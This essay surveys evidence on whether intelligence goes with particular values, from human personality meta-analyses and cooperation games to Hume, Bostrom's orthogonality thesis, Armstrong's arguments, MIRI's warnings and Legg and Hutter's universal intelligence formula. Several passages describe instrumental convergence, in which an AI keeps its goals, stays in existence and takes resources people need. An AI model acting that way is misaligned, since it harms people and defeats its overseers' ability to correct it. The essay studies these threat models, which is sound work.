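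## Whether intelligence goes with particular values in people

Edward Thorndike, Robert Thorndike's father, suggested that virtues and social skills would correlate positively with mental ability, according to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*. If so, kindness would belong in the positive manifold with vocabulary and arithmetic. Psychologists can now check this with data from hundreds of thousands of people. They have no test for terminal goals, so they look instead at how people describe their own character and interests, how assessors rate them, and how they play games for money.

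### Personality traits

Most personality researchers describe personality using five broad traits, the Big Five. Openness is curiosity about ideas, art and new experiences, and neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood. The other three are extraversion, agreeableness (roughly, getting along with others) and conscientiousness.

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples, totalling 162,636 people who took an intelligence test and one of four standard personality questionnaires. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) included a much wider range of questionnaires and, according to its methods chapter, *Our Methodology*, covered 1,325 studies from more than 50 countries. The table gives the average correlations with general intelligence, before correction for unreliable measurement.

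| Trait | Anglim and colleagues | Stanek and Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Extraversion | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Each figure in the first column comes from at least 109,000 people, and each in the second from at least 280,000. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, samples this large leave little doubt that the averages are small.

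Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Openness and intelligence correlate at 0.2, so they share 4% of their variance. If both follow the usual bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence are also above average in openness, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Mental abilities are much more closely related to each other than intelligence is to openness. In the samples of Anglim and colleagues that tested both, fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge correlated at 0.41 on average, a shared variance of 17%.

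Stanek and Ones's book, *Of Anchors & Sails*, uses a guide that treats a correlation of 0.1 as small, 0.2 as medium and of some practical use, and 0.3 as large. That guide is reasonable for an employer screening thousands of applicants, but a correlation of 0.2 doesn't help much in guessing what one clever person wants.

A broad trait can also combine narrower traits that are related to intelligence in opposite directions. Anglim and colleagues found that the 30 narrow traits in the most widely used questionnaire together accounted for 16% of the variance in intelligence, against 5% for its five broad traits. So a person's profile across the narrow traits is related to intelligence almost as closely as fluid reasoning is to crystallised knowledge. But the strongest single contributor was interest in ideas, at 0.25, and liking intellectual problems is close to being good at them.

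The personality traits closest to moral values are almost uncorrelated with intelligence. Honesty–humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed, had a correlation of 0.02 with intelligence among 32,165 people. The correlation for altruism was −0.07 on one questionnaire and −0.01 on another.

Compassion may have a weak positive correlation with general mental ability, but the figure of 0.26 that Stanek and Ones report depends on one survey. That figure, corrected for unreliability, comes from 357,568 people, and all but 3,021 of them took part in Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. Stanek and Ones repeated their calculations without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*. The correlation for compassion fell to −0.01, and the one for industriousness fell from 0.32 to 0.13. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation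 of 0.10 for a different compassion scale, in ten samples with 3,044 people.

### Interests, dark traits and politics

Personality traits, such as being anxious or outgoing, mostly describe how people behave, whatever they are trying to achieve. Vocational interests are closer to goals, because they concern the activities people would choose. In 1943 the psychologist Edward Strong compared a person to a motor boat, with abilities as the motor that sets its speed and interests as the rudder that sets its direction. The comparison is similar to Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and final goals, but it doesn't show whether people with greater abilities tend to have similar interests.

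Intelligence goes with particular values to some extent. *Interests and intelligence* (Pässler, Beinicke and Hell, 2015) combined 27 studies with 55,297 people, about 14,000 of whom contributed to the figures for general intelligence. Intelligence correlated at 0.28 with investigative interests, meaning a liking for science, and at 0.23 with realistic interests, such as working with tools and machines. It correlated at −0.19 with social interests, meaning a preference for working with people. These correlations are corrected for unreliability, and even the largest amounts to 8% shared variance.

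The correlation between interests and ability also depends on which ability is measured. Artistic interests had almost no correlation with general intelligence (−0.03), but correlated at 0.22 with verbal ability and −0.18 with numerical ability. People seem to like what they are good at, so their interests depend partly on which abilities they have.

The correlations may also change over time. Pässler and colleagues found that, among men, realistic interests went with lower intelligence in older birth cohorts and with higher intelligence in younger ones. They had few samples for some decades, so the trend is uncertain. If the trend is real, it resembles the case of the robot factory whose customers changed their tastes.

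Psychopathy is a harder test of whether clever people are kinder, because it involves a lack of concern for others. Psychologists group it with Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and narcissism as the "dark triad". *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, reports a correlation of −0.075 between psychopathy and intelligence across 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02, but they came from far smaller samples and neither differed reliably from zero. An earlier review of 48 samples, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, also found no support for the "evil genius" idea that highly intelligent people tend to be exploitative.

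If both traits follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.075 means that about 44 of every 100 people who score two standard deviations above average on psychopathy would have above-average intelligence. The small negative correlation may not reflect a difference in values. It came from the part of psychopathy that covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and crime, while superficial charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence. Impulsiveness is partly a failure to plan. A criminal record also raises the score on some psychopathy tests, so an offender clever enough to avoid arrest may score lower than an equally callous one who gets caught.

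One result in the same paper suggests a stronger relation. When the author pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation was −0.32, although most of the separate data sets gave about −0.1. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relation. But pooling can also create a correlation if one institution's inmates score higher on psychopathy and lower on the intelligence test than another's. The average over 34,253 people therefore seems more reliable.

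Anglim and colleagues cite earlier research in which intelligence correlated negatively with conservative values. In their own analysis, a scale for liberal and unconventional views correlated with intelligence at 0.16, which means the two share just under 3% of their variance. Political views mix values with beliefs about facts, so two people who care equally about the poor may disagree about a minimum wage because they expect it to have different effects on employment.

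### Other causes of a correlation

Even when intelligence correlates with a value, it may not have changed that value, because schooling could affect both. Suppose years of schooling correlate at 0.45 with both test scores and liberal views, and nothing else connects scores with views. Scores and views will then correlate at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, even if cleverer people are no more liberal than others with the same schooling. Social class can work the same way, since a child's family influences both the quality of their education and the opinions they hear at home.

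The liberal-views scale fits this explanation fairly well. It correlated at 0.22 with crystallised (learned) knowledge, but at 0.15 with fluid reasoning. Interest in ideas correlated almost equally with the two, at 0.27 and 0.25. This does not fit well with another theory, that curious people become knowledgeable because they put more effort into learning. If curiosity worked mainly in that way, it should correlate more strongly with knowledge than with reasoning.

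In samples with an average age of 60 or more, neuroticism correlated with intelligence at −0.24, about three times the figure for younger adults. Anglim and colleagues suggest that health problems may also contribute to the correlation, by both lowering test scores and making people more anxious or depressed.

Most of these studies also rely on people's descriptions of themselves. The correlation between openness and intelligence was 0.18 in ordinary research settings but only 0.06 where the results mattered to the participants, typically in job applications. Applicants have a reason to say they are curious even if they aren't. Even without such pressure, people's ratings of their own intelligence correlate with their test scores at only about 0.33. Ratings of one's own honesty may well be less accurate, because a dishonest person can claim to be honest. The relation between intelligence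 and moral traits could therefore be somewhat stronger than the near-zero correlations suggest.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Games let researchers watch what people do instead of relying on how they describe themselves. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) formed groups that differed in intelligence scores but were otherwise very similar. The players then played one another repeatedly in games where both sides could profit from cooperating. Higher intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run, especially when cheating brought an immediate gain but a later loss. Differences in agreeableness and conscientiousness also affected cooperation, but only temporarily.

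Even a purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate in such games, so cooperation in them doesn't show that intelligence makes people kinder. In an example with made-up payoffs, two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 3 dollars, and if both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. After each round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average.

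Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat and then cheats for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect to earn $3 a round for four rounds, or $12. If you always cheat, you get $5 in the first round and can expect $1 in each of three more, or $8 in total. A player who looks only at the current round cheats, because $5 is more than $3, while one who thinks ahead cooperates. Both want as much money as possible for themselves.

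*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, describes a related experiment that supports this reading. Players were told how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the structure just described, this information reduced cooperation because the more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. Such distrust doesn't by itself show a lack of kindness, since even a generous person may expect a partner to make mistakes. The Battle of the Sexes provides stronger evidence. In this game, both players earn more if they make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. When the difference between the two players' rewards was small, the more intelligent players used the information to try to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination fell.

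The results can be explained without assuming that intelligence alters people's values, just as the shopkeeper in the earlier example can be explained as giving correct change without being honest. Real players may well have some concern for each other, and the experiments don't rule out that intelligence strengthens it.

### From people to other minds

All these correlations describe differences within one species. People have the same basic brain structure, and nearly all of them have an evolved desire for food, company and the respect of others. The studies measure differences among people who share these desires, such as whether someone would rather be an engineer or a nurse. Presumably none of the 162,636 people in the analysis by Anglim and colleagues had a main goal very unlike other people's, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world.

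A weak correlation in people is therefore poor evidence that intelligence and goals are independent in other minds. Examining only the block-sorting robots in the earlier example would not show whether another factory could build a robot that collects stamps. Human intelligence also spans a narrow range compared with that of all possible minds, and a relation between intelligence and goals might appear only far above that range.

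A strong correlation would have been just as hard to extend to other kinds of minds. If intelligent people were nearly always kind, the cause might be schooling, or genes that happen to affect both reasoning and sympathy in humans. An engineer building a mind with a different design would not have to reproduce either cause.

Single cases are more informative about what is possible. One highly intelligent psychopath is enough to show that human-level intelligence does not guarantee concern for others, and psychiatrists have described such people since at least 1941. But even they mostly want familiar things like money, status and excitement. They show that intelligence can occur without one common human value, but not that it could be combined with almost any goal.

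## The orthogonality thesis is stated, 2003 to 2013

Studies of people can't show whether a mind could have almost any goal, because people's goals are too alike. From 2003, a few philosophers and AI researchers instead asked what reasoning contributes to motivation in any mind, and which combinations of intelligence and goals someone could in theory build. The question about reasoning is much older than computers.

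### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that most moral philosophers told people to let reason govern their passions, by which he meant all desires and emotions. He thought this advice was confused, because reason alone can neither move anyone to act nor oppose a passion. By reasoning we learn what is true and what causes what, but we act on that knowledge only if we already care about the result. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and knowing the total would not make him do anything if he had no use for it.

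Reasoning can still change what people want. Someone who craves a fruit because it looks delicious will stop craving it on learning that it tastes foul. Hume allowed that a desire can loosely be called unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or when the person chooses means that won't work, but strictly, he thought, the mistake is in the person's judgement and not in the desire. He thought a desire that involves no such mistake isn't contrary to reason, even a desire to see the whole world destroyed rather than have a finger scratched. In the terms used earlier, reason can correct instrumental goals but not terminal ones.

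Hume argued that only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse. When people seem to restrain a desire by thinking, he held, they are often moved by a calm passion, such as benevolence or love of life, which they feel so faintly that they mistake it for reasoning. If he was right, a clever person who seems to have reasoned their way to kindness already had some, and a mind with none would not acquire it by thinking harder.

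The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes his main argument as largely empirical. Hume looked at how human reasoning works and found that it always served some desire the person already had. That is evidence about people, and extending it to every possible mind would take a further argument. Modern followers of Hume usually say that a belief without a desire does not move anyone to act. The passages they usually quote, some of which *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* reproduces, are about reason rather than belief, so the modern doctrine may not be exactly Hume's.

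### Machines without human motives

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar separation without mentioning Hume. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom thought such a system might have serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to rebel, or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. He offered little argument for either possibility beyond saying it seemed plausible.

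The paper is clearer about moral knowledge. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to answer ethical questions better than any human, insofar as they can be answered by reasoning and weighing evidence. He also thought that its designers would have to choose its original motivations, and that humanity's future might depend on their choice. Both claims can be true only if a system can work out what is right without being motivated to do it.

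Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever top goal it started with. A true friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you, because the friend cares now about what happens to you later. Similarly, a system whose goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer if it changed that goal, so it would have a reason to keep it. Bostrom limited this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, which people may not have. In 2012 he added exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

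The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned against assuming that other minds have human motives. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the mind of whoever is looking at her.

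Yudkowsky's blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, from the same year, applies the point to AI. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers every other way of building a mind. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, so there is no reason to expect one answer to the question of what "AIs" will want.

This is a good reason not to assume that machines will have human goals, but it does not show that any particular goal is possible for an intelligent machine. In Arbital's numerical version of the argument, if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has a certain property has a huge number of chances to be true. Arbital acknowledges that this applies to every property of a mind, not just its goals. A huge number of possible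 minds also doesn't guarantee that any of them has a particular combination of properties, just as none of the infinitely many even numbers is odd.

### Bostrom's statement of 2012

*The Superintelligent Will* gave the idea its name and its usual wording. Bostrom wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". He then restated this as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The restatement is more careful, because "freely vary" might suggest that someone could move an existing agent along either axis, whereas "in principle" requires only that each combination be possible.

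The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. One is the very simple system that lacks the memory for complex goals. Bostrom also considered what an agent needs to have a goal at all. A sentence stored in a computer is not the computer's goal unless it affects what the computer does, and connecting a goal to an agent's decisions takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Another exception involves minds that can modify themselves. A clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid could exist, but it might not stay clever for long.

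None of these exceptions rules out the case that worried Bostrom, a highly intelligent agent with a simple goal such as calculating the digits of pi. Such an agent would have ample memory and processing power, and its goal would give it no reason to make itself stupid.

Bostrom used Hume's theory to answer one possible objection. Someone might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things, such as that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would then motivate it. If beliefs alone never motivate, the objection fails. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

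- An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. It could feel some reluctance to be cruel and still always want paperclips more.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be brilliant at planning without ever coming to believe that cruelty is wrong.
- An agent might be so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, yet its builders could still make it pursue any given goal.

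Some of these replies are stronger than others. The reply about overriding desires assumes that an agent can desire almost anything, as strongly as necessary, which is close to what Bostrom was trying to establish. The reply about alien minds explicitly assumes that somebody could build such a system to pursue any goal. The reply that intelligence need not bring the motivating beliefs assumes less, because it depends only on whether skill at planning requires moral insight.

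Bostrom also argued that even if there are objective moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be excellent at choosing means to ends but lack whatever else it needs to understand them fully. Some philosophers would not call such an agent fully rational, as with Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. But a powerful system can change the world a great deal whether or not it counts as rational.

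Bostrom added that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". A machine might be excellent at designing power stations but poor at predicting how people living nearby will react to them. The thesis therefore doesn't require all abilities to rise together, although his graph shows intelligence on a single axis. If a mind's abilities can differ widely, a more exact version would be that more or less any profile of abilities could go with more or less any final goal.

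Agents can still be predictable if the thesis is true. Competent designers might succeed in giving a system the goal they intended, and a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Behaviour can also be predicted through what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could therefore harm people, without any hostility towards them, by taking resources they need.

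### Two agents with the same forecasts

Decision theory gives a simple picture of how intelligence and goals could be separate. For each available action, an agent predicts how likely each outcome is. It multiplies each probability by the value it places on that outcome and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. Then it chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a river runs past a meadow and has two gates. Action A, opening the north gate, will flood the meadow with probability 0.8. Action B, opening the south gate, will flood it with probability 0.3. A rice grower wants the flood, outcome X, and assigns it a value of 1 and a dry meadow a value of 0. A shepherd wants to avoid X and reverses these values.

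| | Probability of a flood | Expected utility for the rice grower | Expected utility for the shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the north gate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B: open the south gate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The rice grower chooses A and the shepherd chooses B only because their values differ. They agree about the river and make identical forecasts, so neither could change the other's mind by pointing out a fact about it.

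Better forecasting also helps both of them equally. Suppose each has a faulty map that swaps the two gates. The rice grower opens the south gate and gets a flood with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8. The shepherd opens the north gate and keeps the meadow dry with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7. A correct map raises each one's chance of success by 0.5, so in this example an agent's goal doesn't affect how much it gains from being well informed.

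Decision theory assumes this separation from the start, so the example shows only that the orthogonality thesis is true of agents that really work this way. Many agents don't, including people and neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models. An observer might be able to describe such an agent's choices with a table of values even if the agent contains no table that anyone could replace.

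### Armstrong's argument, step by step

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to argue for the thesis without relying on that picture. He began by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent whose goal is to be much less efficient could hardly have become intelligent, let alone remained so. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excluded goals too complex to use, such as one the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it checks.

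Since anyone can make an intelligent agent less intelligent, Armstrong needed to defend the thesis only for highly intelligent agents. His restricted thesis is that such agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals. He argued for it in three stages.

**Idealised agents.** AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an agent that chooses its actions to earn as much reward as possible. By Hutter's measure, no other agent does significantly better. The reward can be for anything measurable, so the same formula describes an ideal maker of paperclips and an ideal protector of whales. No computer could run AIXI, but it supports the thesis if "possible agent" is taken in the widest sense.

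Armstrong then turned to agents that could exist in our universe. He imagined giving an AIXI-like designer, which could not itself exist, some goal, G, and asking it to design a physically possible machine that would achieve G. Anyone who denies that an efficient agent with goal G is possible must hold that even this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive could neither build such an agent nor pursue G effectively itself. Armstrong found the last claim especially hard to believe, given what people will do when they have a reason.

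This stage has two gaps. First, the version of AIXI that a computer could in theory run has goals only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. As Arbital points out, it would not be easy to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds in the outside world. Second, a society that worked hard at a goal G for pay or under threat would pursue G only as a means. Armstrong counted an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so the society has the goal G by his test, but G is not a terminal goal by the usual definition.

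Armstrong next assumed that people can build AI about as capable as a person. The easiest case is a design with an explicit table of values, because its builders could replace the table. For other designs, he started from human goals, which include those of saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. He argued that we could probably build an AI with any goal that some human has had, for example by copying that person's brain into a computer. Training or artificial evolution could then push the goal further than any human has taken it.

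He also proposed turning means into ends. A person with a gun to their head may put great effort and all their intelligence into a task they care nothing about. A designer could build both the threatened person and the threat into one machine, by combining a planner whose main goal is to survive with a simple monitor that erases the planner if it stops making progress towards G. The combined machine would pursue G with human-level intelligence, even though the planner had a different goal. Another proposal was an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of one particular agent, which is already close to how vengeful people behave.

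Armstrong thought the orthogonality thesis was most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent agents, because people would have to reach superintelligence by some process, and that process might restrict the agents' goals. He distinguished two views that oppose the thesis. Incompleteness is the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we could design could have. Convergence is the view that every superintelligence we could design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

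Armstrong's main argument against convergence is that it would have to happen even when designers were trying to prevent it. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips and could build a superintelligence would want its creation to share that goal, and would use everything it knew to make sure it did. Convergence requires nearly every such attempt to fail, whatever the goal and however well the designer understood the danger. He also asked why failed attempts should all lead to the same few goals, since faulty engineering might just as well produce a wider range of them.

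Another argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. If a human-level AI with goal G were connected to an Oracle, it could ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. For the meadow, the Oracle would report 0.8 and 0.3, and both the rice grower and the shepherd could use its answer. Armstrong concluded that if the thesis is wrong, Oracles must be impossible to build, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

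The argument works only if someone can build the Oracle, a powerful predictor, without also giving it goals that interfere with its answers. The human-level AI must also think of the right actions to ask about, unless the Oracle can suggest them. Later critics of the thesis deny that intelligence and goals are this independent.

Armstrong acknowledged that his case against incompleteness was weaker than his case against convergence. The weaker case matters because incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis. He also acknowledged that, for agents people could build, he had made the thesis more likely but had not proved it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly criticizes him for spending most of his effort arguing against an unnecessarily strong view. His argument is strongest as a reply to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to become moral, since that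 is a form of convergence.

### The weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry later stated the thesis in a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that an agent with any level of intelligence and any goal is possible in principle. The strong form adds that the goal makes the agent's thinking no harder, so that "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

No agent could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, whether it was paid to do so or wanted this for its own sake. That doesn't count against the strong form, because the difficulty is in the goal. The strong form would be false if making paperclips for their own sake required some mental defect. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that hid how pointless they are, and the blind spot also made it worse at planning. An agent that made paperclips for money would not need the blind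 spot and could be more intelligent. The weak form might still be true, since the defective agent would exist.

The strong form therefore includes half of what independence in construction requires. In at least some design, a goal need not have side effects on an agent's ability, but installing that goal could still take extra effort.

It also fills one of the gaps in Armstrong's argument. If a society could make paperclips effectively for pay, then by the strong form an agent that wanted only paperclips could make them effectively too. "Which action would produce the most paperclips?" has a factual answer, and a planner can find it without knowing what the paperclips are for.

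### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible and, as with the robot factory, we can't infer from it which are likely. Armstrong's paper can confuse readers on this point because it also defends the claim that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* takes him to mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but says the phrase more naturally means that intelligent agents are about equally likely to have any goal. Armstrong gave no evidence that the goals are about equally likely.

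The thesis also does not imply that a machine has separate components for intelligence and goals that engineers could mix and match. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the thesis as the assumption that the two can be "cleanly factored apart". A commenter replied that, in the version they knew, the thesis is only that for any goal there is a possible AI that would try to achieve it. That could be true even if each goal needed its own design from scratch.

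The orthogonality thesis is not a moral claim. According to Arbital, the possibility of a paperclip maker implies nothing in favour of paperclips, nor that all moralities are equally good. The thesis also allows for kind machines. If intelligence made every mind selfish, nobody could build a superintelligence that cared about people, so anyone who hopes to build one needs at least part of the thesis to be true.

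MIRI's researchers now keep the thesis separate from their predictions about AI. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, uses tiny titanium cubes as its example instead of paperclips. A parent who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would not stop making them on realising that cubes are boring. The page argues that for any mind that could work out how to make cubes for pay, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly drive its actions. That mind might get top marks in an ethics exam and still make cubes, just as it might predict which jokes people will laugh at without finding any of them funny.

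The same page notes that none of this shows how easy it is to create an AI with a given goal, and that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others. MIRI's *The Problem*, first published in 2024 and last updated in December 2025, argues separately that the first superintelligent systems would probably have the wrong goals. Developers train AI systems by rewarding or correcting their behaviour, and MIRI expects this to produce goals that merely coincided with good results during training. It compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who ate well and left us with a taste for sugar and fat that now draws us to junk food.

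In 2012 Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human-like values, because the pi goal is simpler. MIRI, by contrast, now holds that developers don't know how to reliably give a superintelligence any chosen goal. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the preferences easiest to instil by current training methods are complex, strange and unintended. Both views are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, so someone can accept the thesis and still reject MIRI's prediction by disputing its claims about what training does.

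## Whether machine intelligence is one quantity, 2007 to 2026

Bostrom's graph has a single axis for intelligence, which implies that any two minds can be ranked. This is a tolerable simplification for people, because human mental abilities correlate. Machine abilities need not correlate in the same way. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it isn't obvious whether it should rank above or below a mouse.

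### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a scale that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had devised AIXI, the ideal agent in Armstrong's argument. They took intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

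Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. How the agent works inside makes no difference.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the pattern of rewards defines the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1.
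- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit.
- Σ adds up the weighted results for every environment a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for expecting the simpler pattern.

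Suppose there are only three environments: a coin-guessing game with a 3-bit program, a maze with a 5-bit program and chess with a 10-bit program. Real programs would be far longer. The environments' weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A chess machine that earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.5 in each of the two easier environments and nothing at chess scores about 0.078, 80 times as much.

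Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They pointed out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They were less sure about humans, whose brains are largely specialised for handling information from human senses.

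Each environment comes with its own goal, so the formula measures how well an agent serves whatever goal it is given. This is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. But the formula is a poor measure of agents that have their own terminal goals. A brilliant planner that wanted only paperclips, and had no use for the rewards, could score as low as an agent that acted at random.

### The ranking depends on the weights

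The weights largely decide an agent's score. Only finitely many environments have programs of 100 bits or fewer, so almost all environments are more complex than that. Yet the simple ones almost completely determine the score, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. That justification does have a gap, because a preference for simple explanations is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more.

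A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter noted that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. But because the weights halve with each bit, a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In a language with the rules of chess built in, the chess program might need 2 bits, the coin game 6 and the maze 8. The chess machine would then score 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.01, reversing their ranking.

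Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on how environments are weighted. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no further reward, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, although Hutter designed it to be the best possible agent. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is also a weighting under which it scores almost the maximum.

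Leike and Hutter considered such weightings unnatural, but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. So it is easy to define a single scale for all machines, because any set of weights produces one, but hard to justify one set over another.

### One improvable thing or many skills

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The answer depended partly on what intelligence consists of.

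Yudkowsky thought of machine intelligence largely as one thing that could be improved. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on a similar plan, and the differences evolved in only a few million years. Yet humans have walked on the Moon without having evolved an instinct for space travel. A modest change in design seems to have improved performance at almost everything. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly make many such changes.

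Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and specific skills, built up piece by piece. He defended Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. He thought one clever design change would seldom help much. He also expected AI projects to buy and copy each other's improvements, as companies do, so none would get very far ahead.

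The comparison with chimpanzees partly supports both of them. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk in sentences or do algebra, so access to human knowledge isn't enough. But a person who grew up alone on an island would not build a rocket. Human achievements seem to require both a general capacity to learn and a large body of knowledge to learn from.

Yudkowsky and Hanson later argued about game-playing programs. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Unlike Deep Blue, it had learned much of its skill from examples and practice, but it too could play only one game. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw this as a sign that a simple, general design could replace a lot of accumulated knowledge, while Hanson thought a single game was weak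 evidence about tasks in general. Later that year DeepMind used one fairly general learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate system for each game.

With language models, the finished systems became broader too. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) argues that OpenAI succeeded by giving one large network more computing power and data, while rival approaches relied on expert knowledge of particular subjects. GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-3 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of the SAT. This favours Yudkowsky's view of design over Hanson's enthusiasm for hand-built knowledge. However, the data was largely human writing, the sort of accumulated knowledge that Hanson considered important.

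### No ladder of minds

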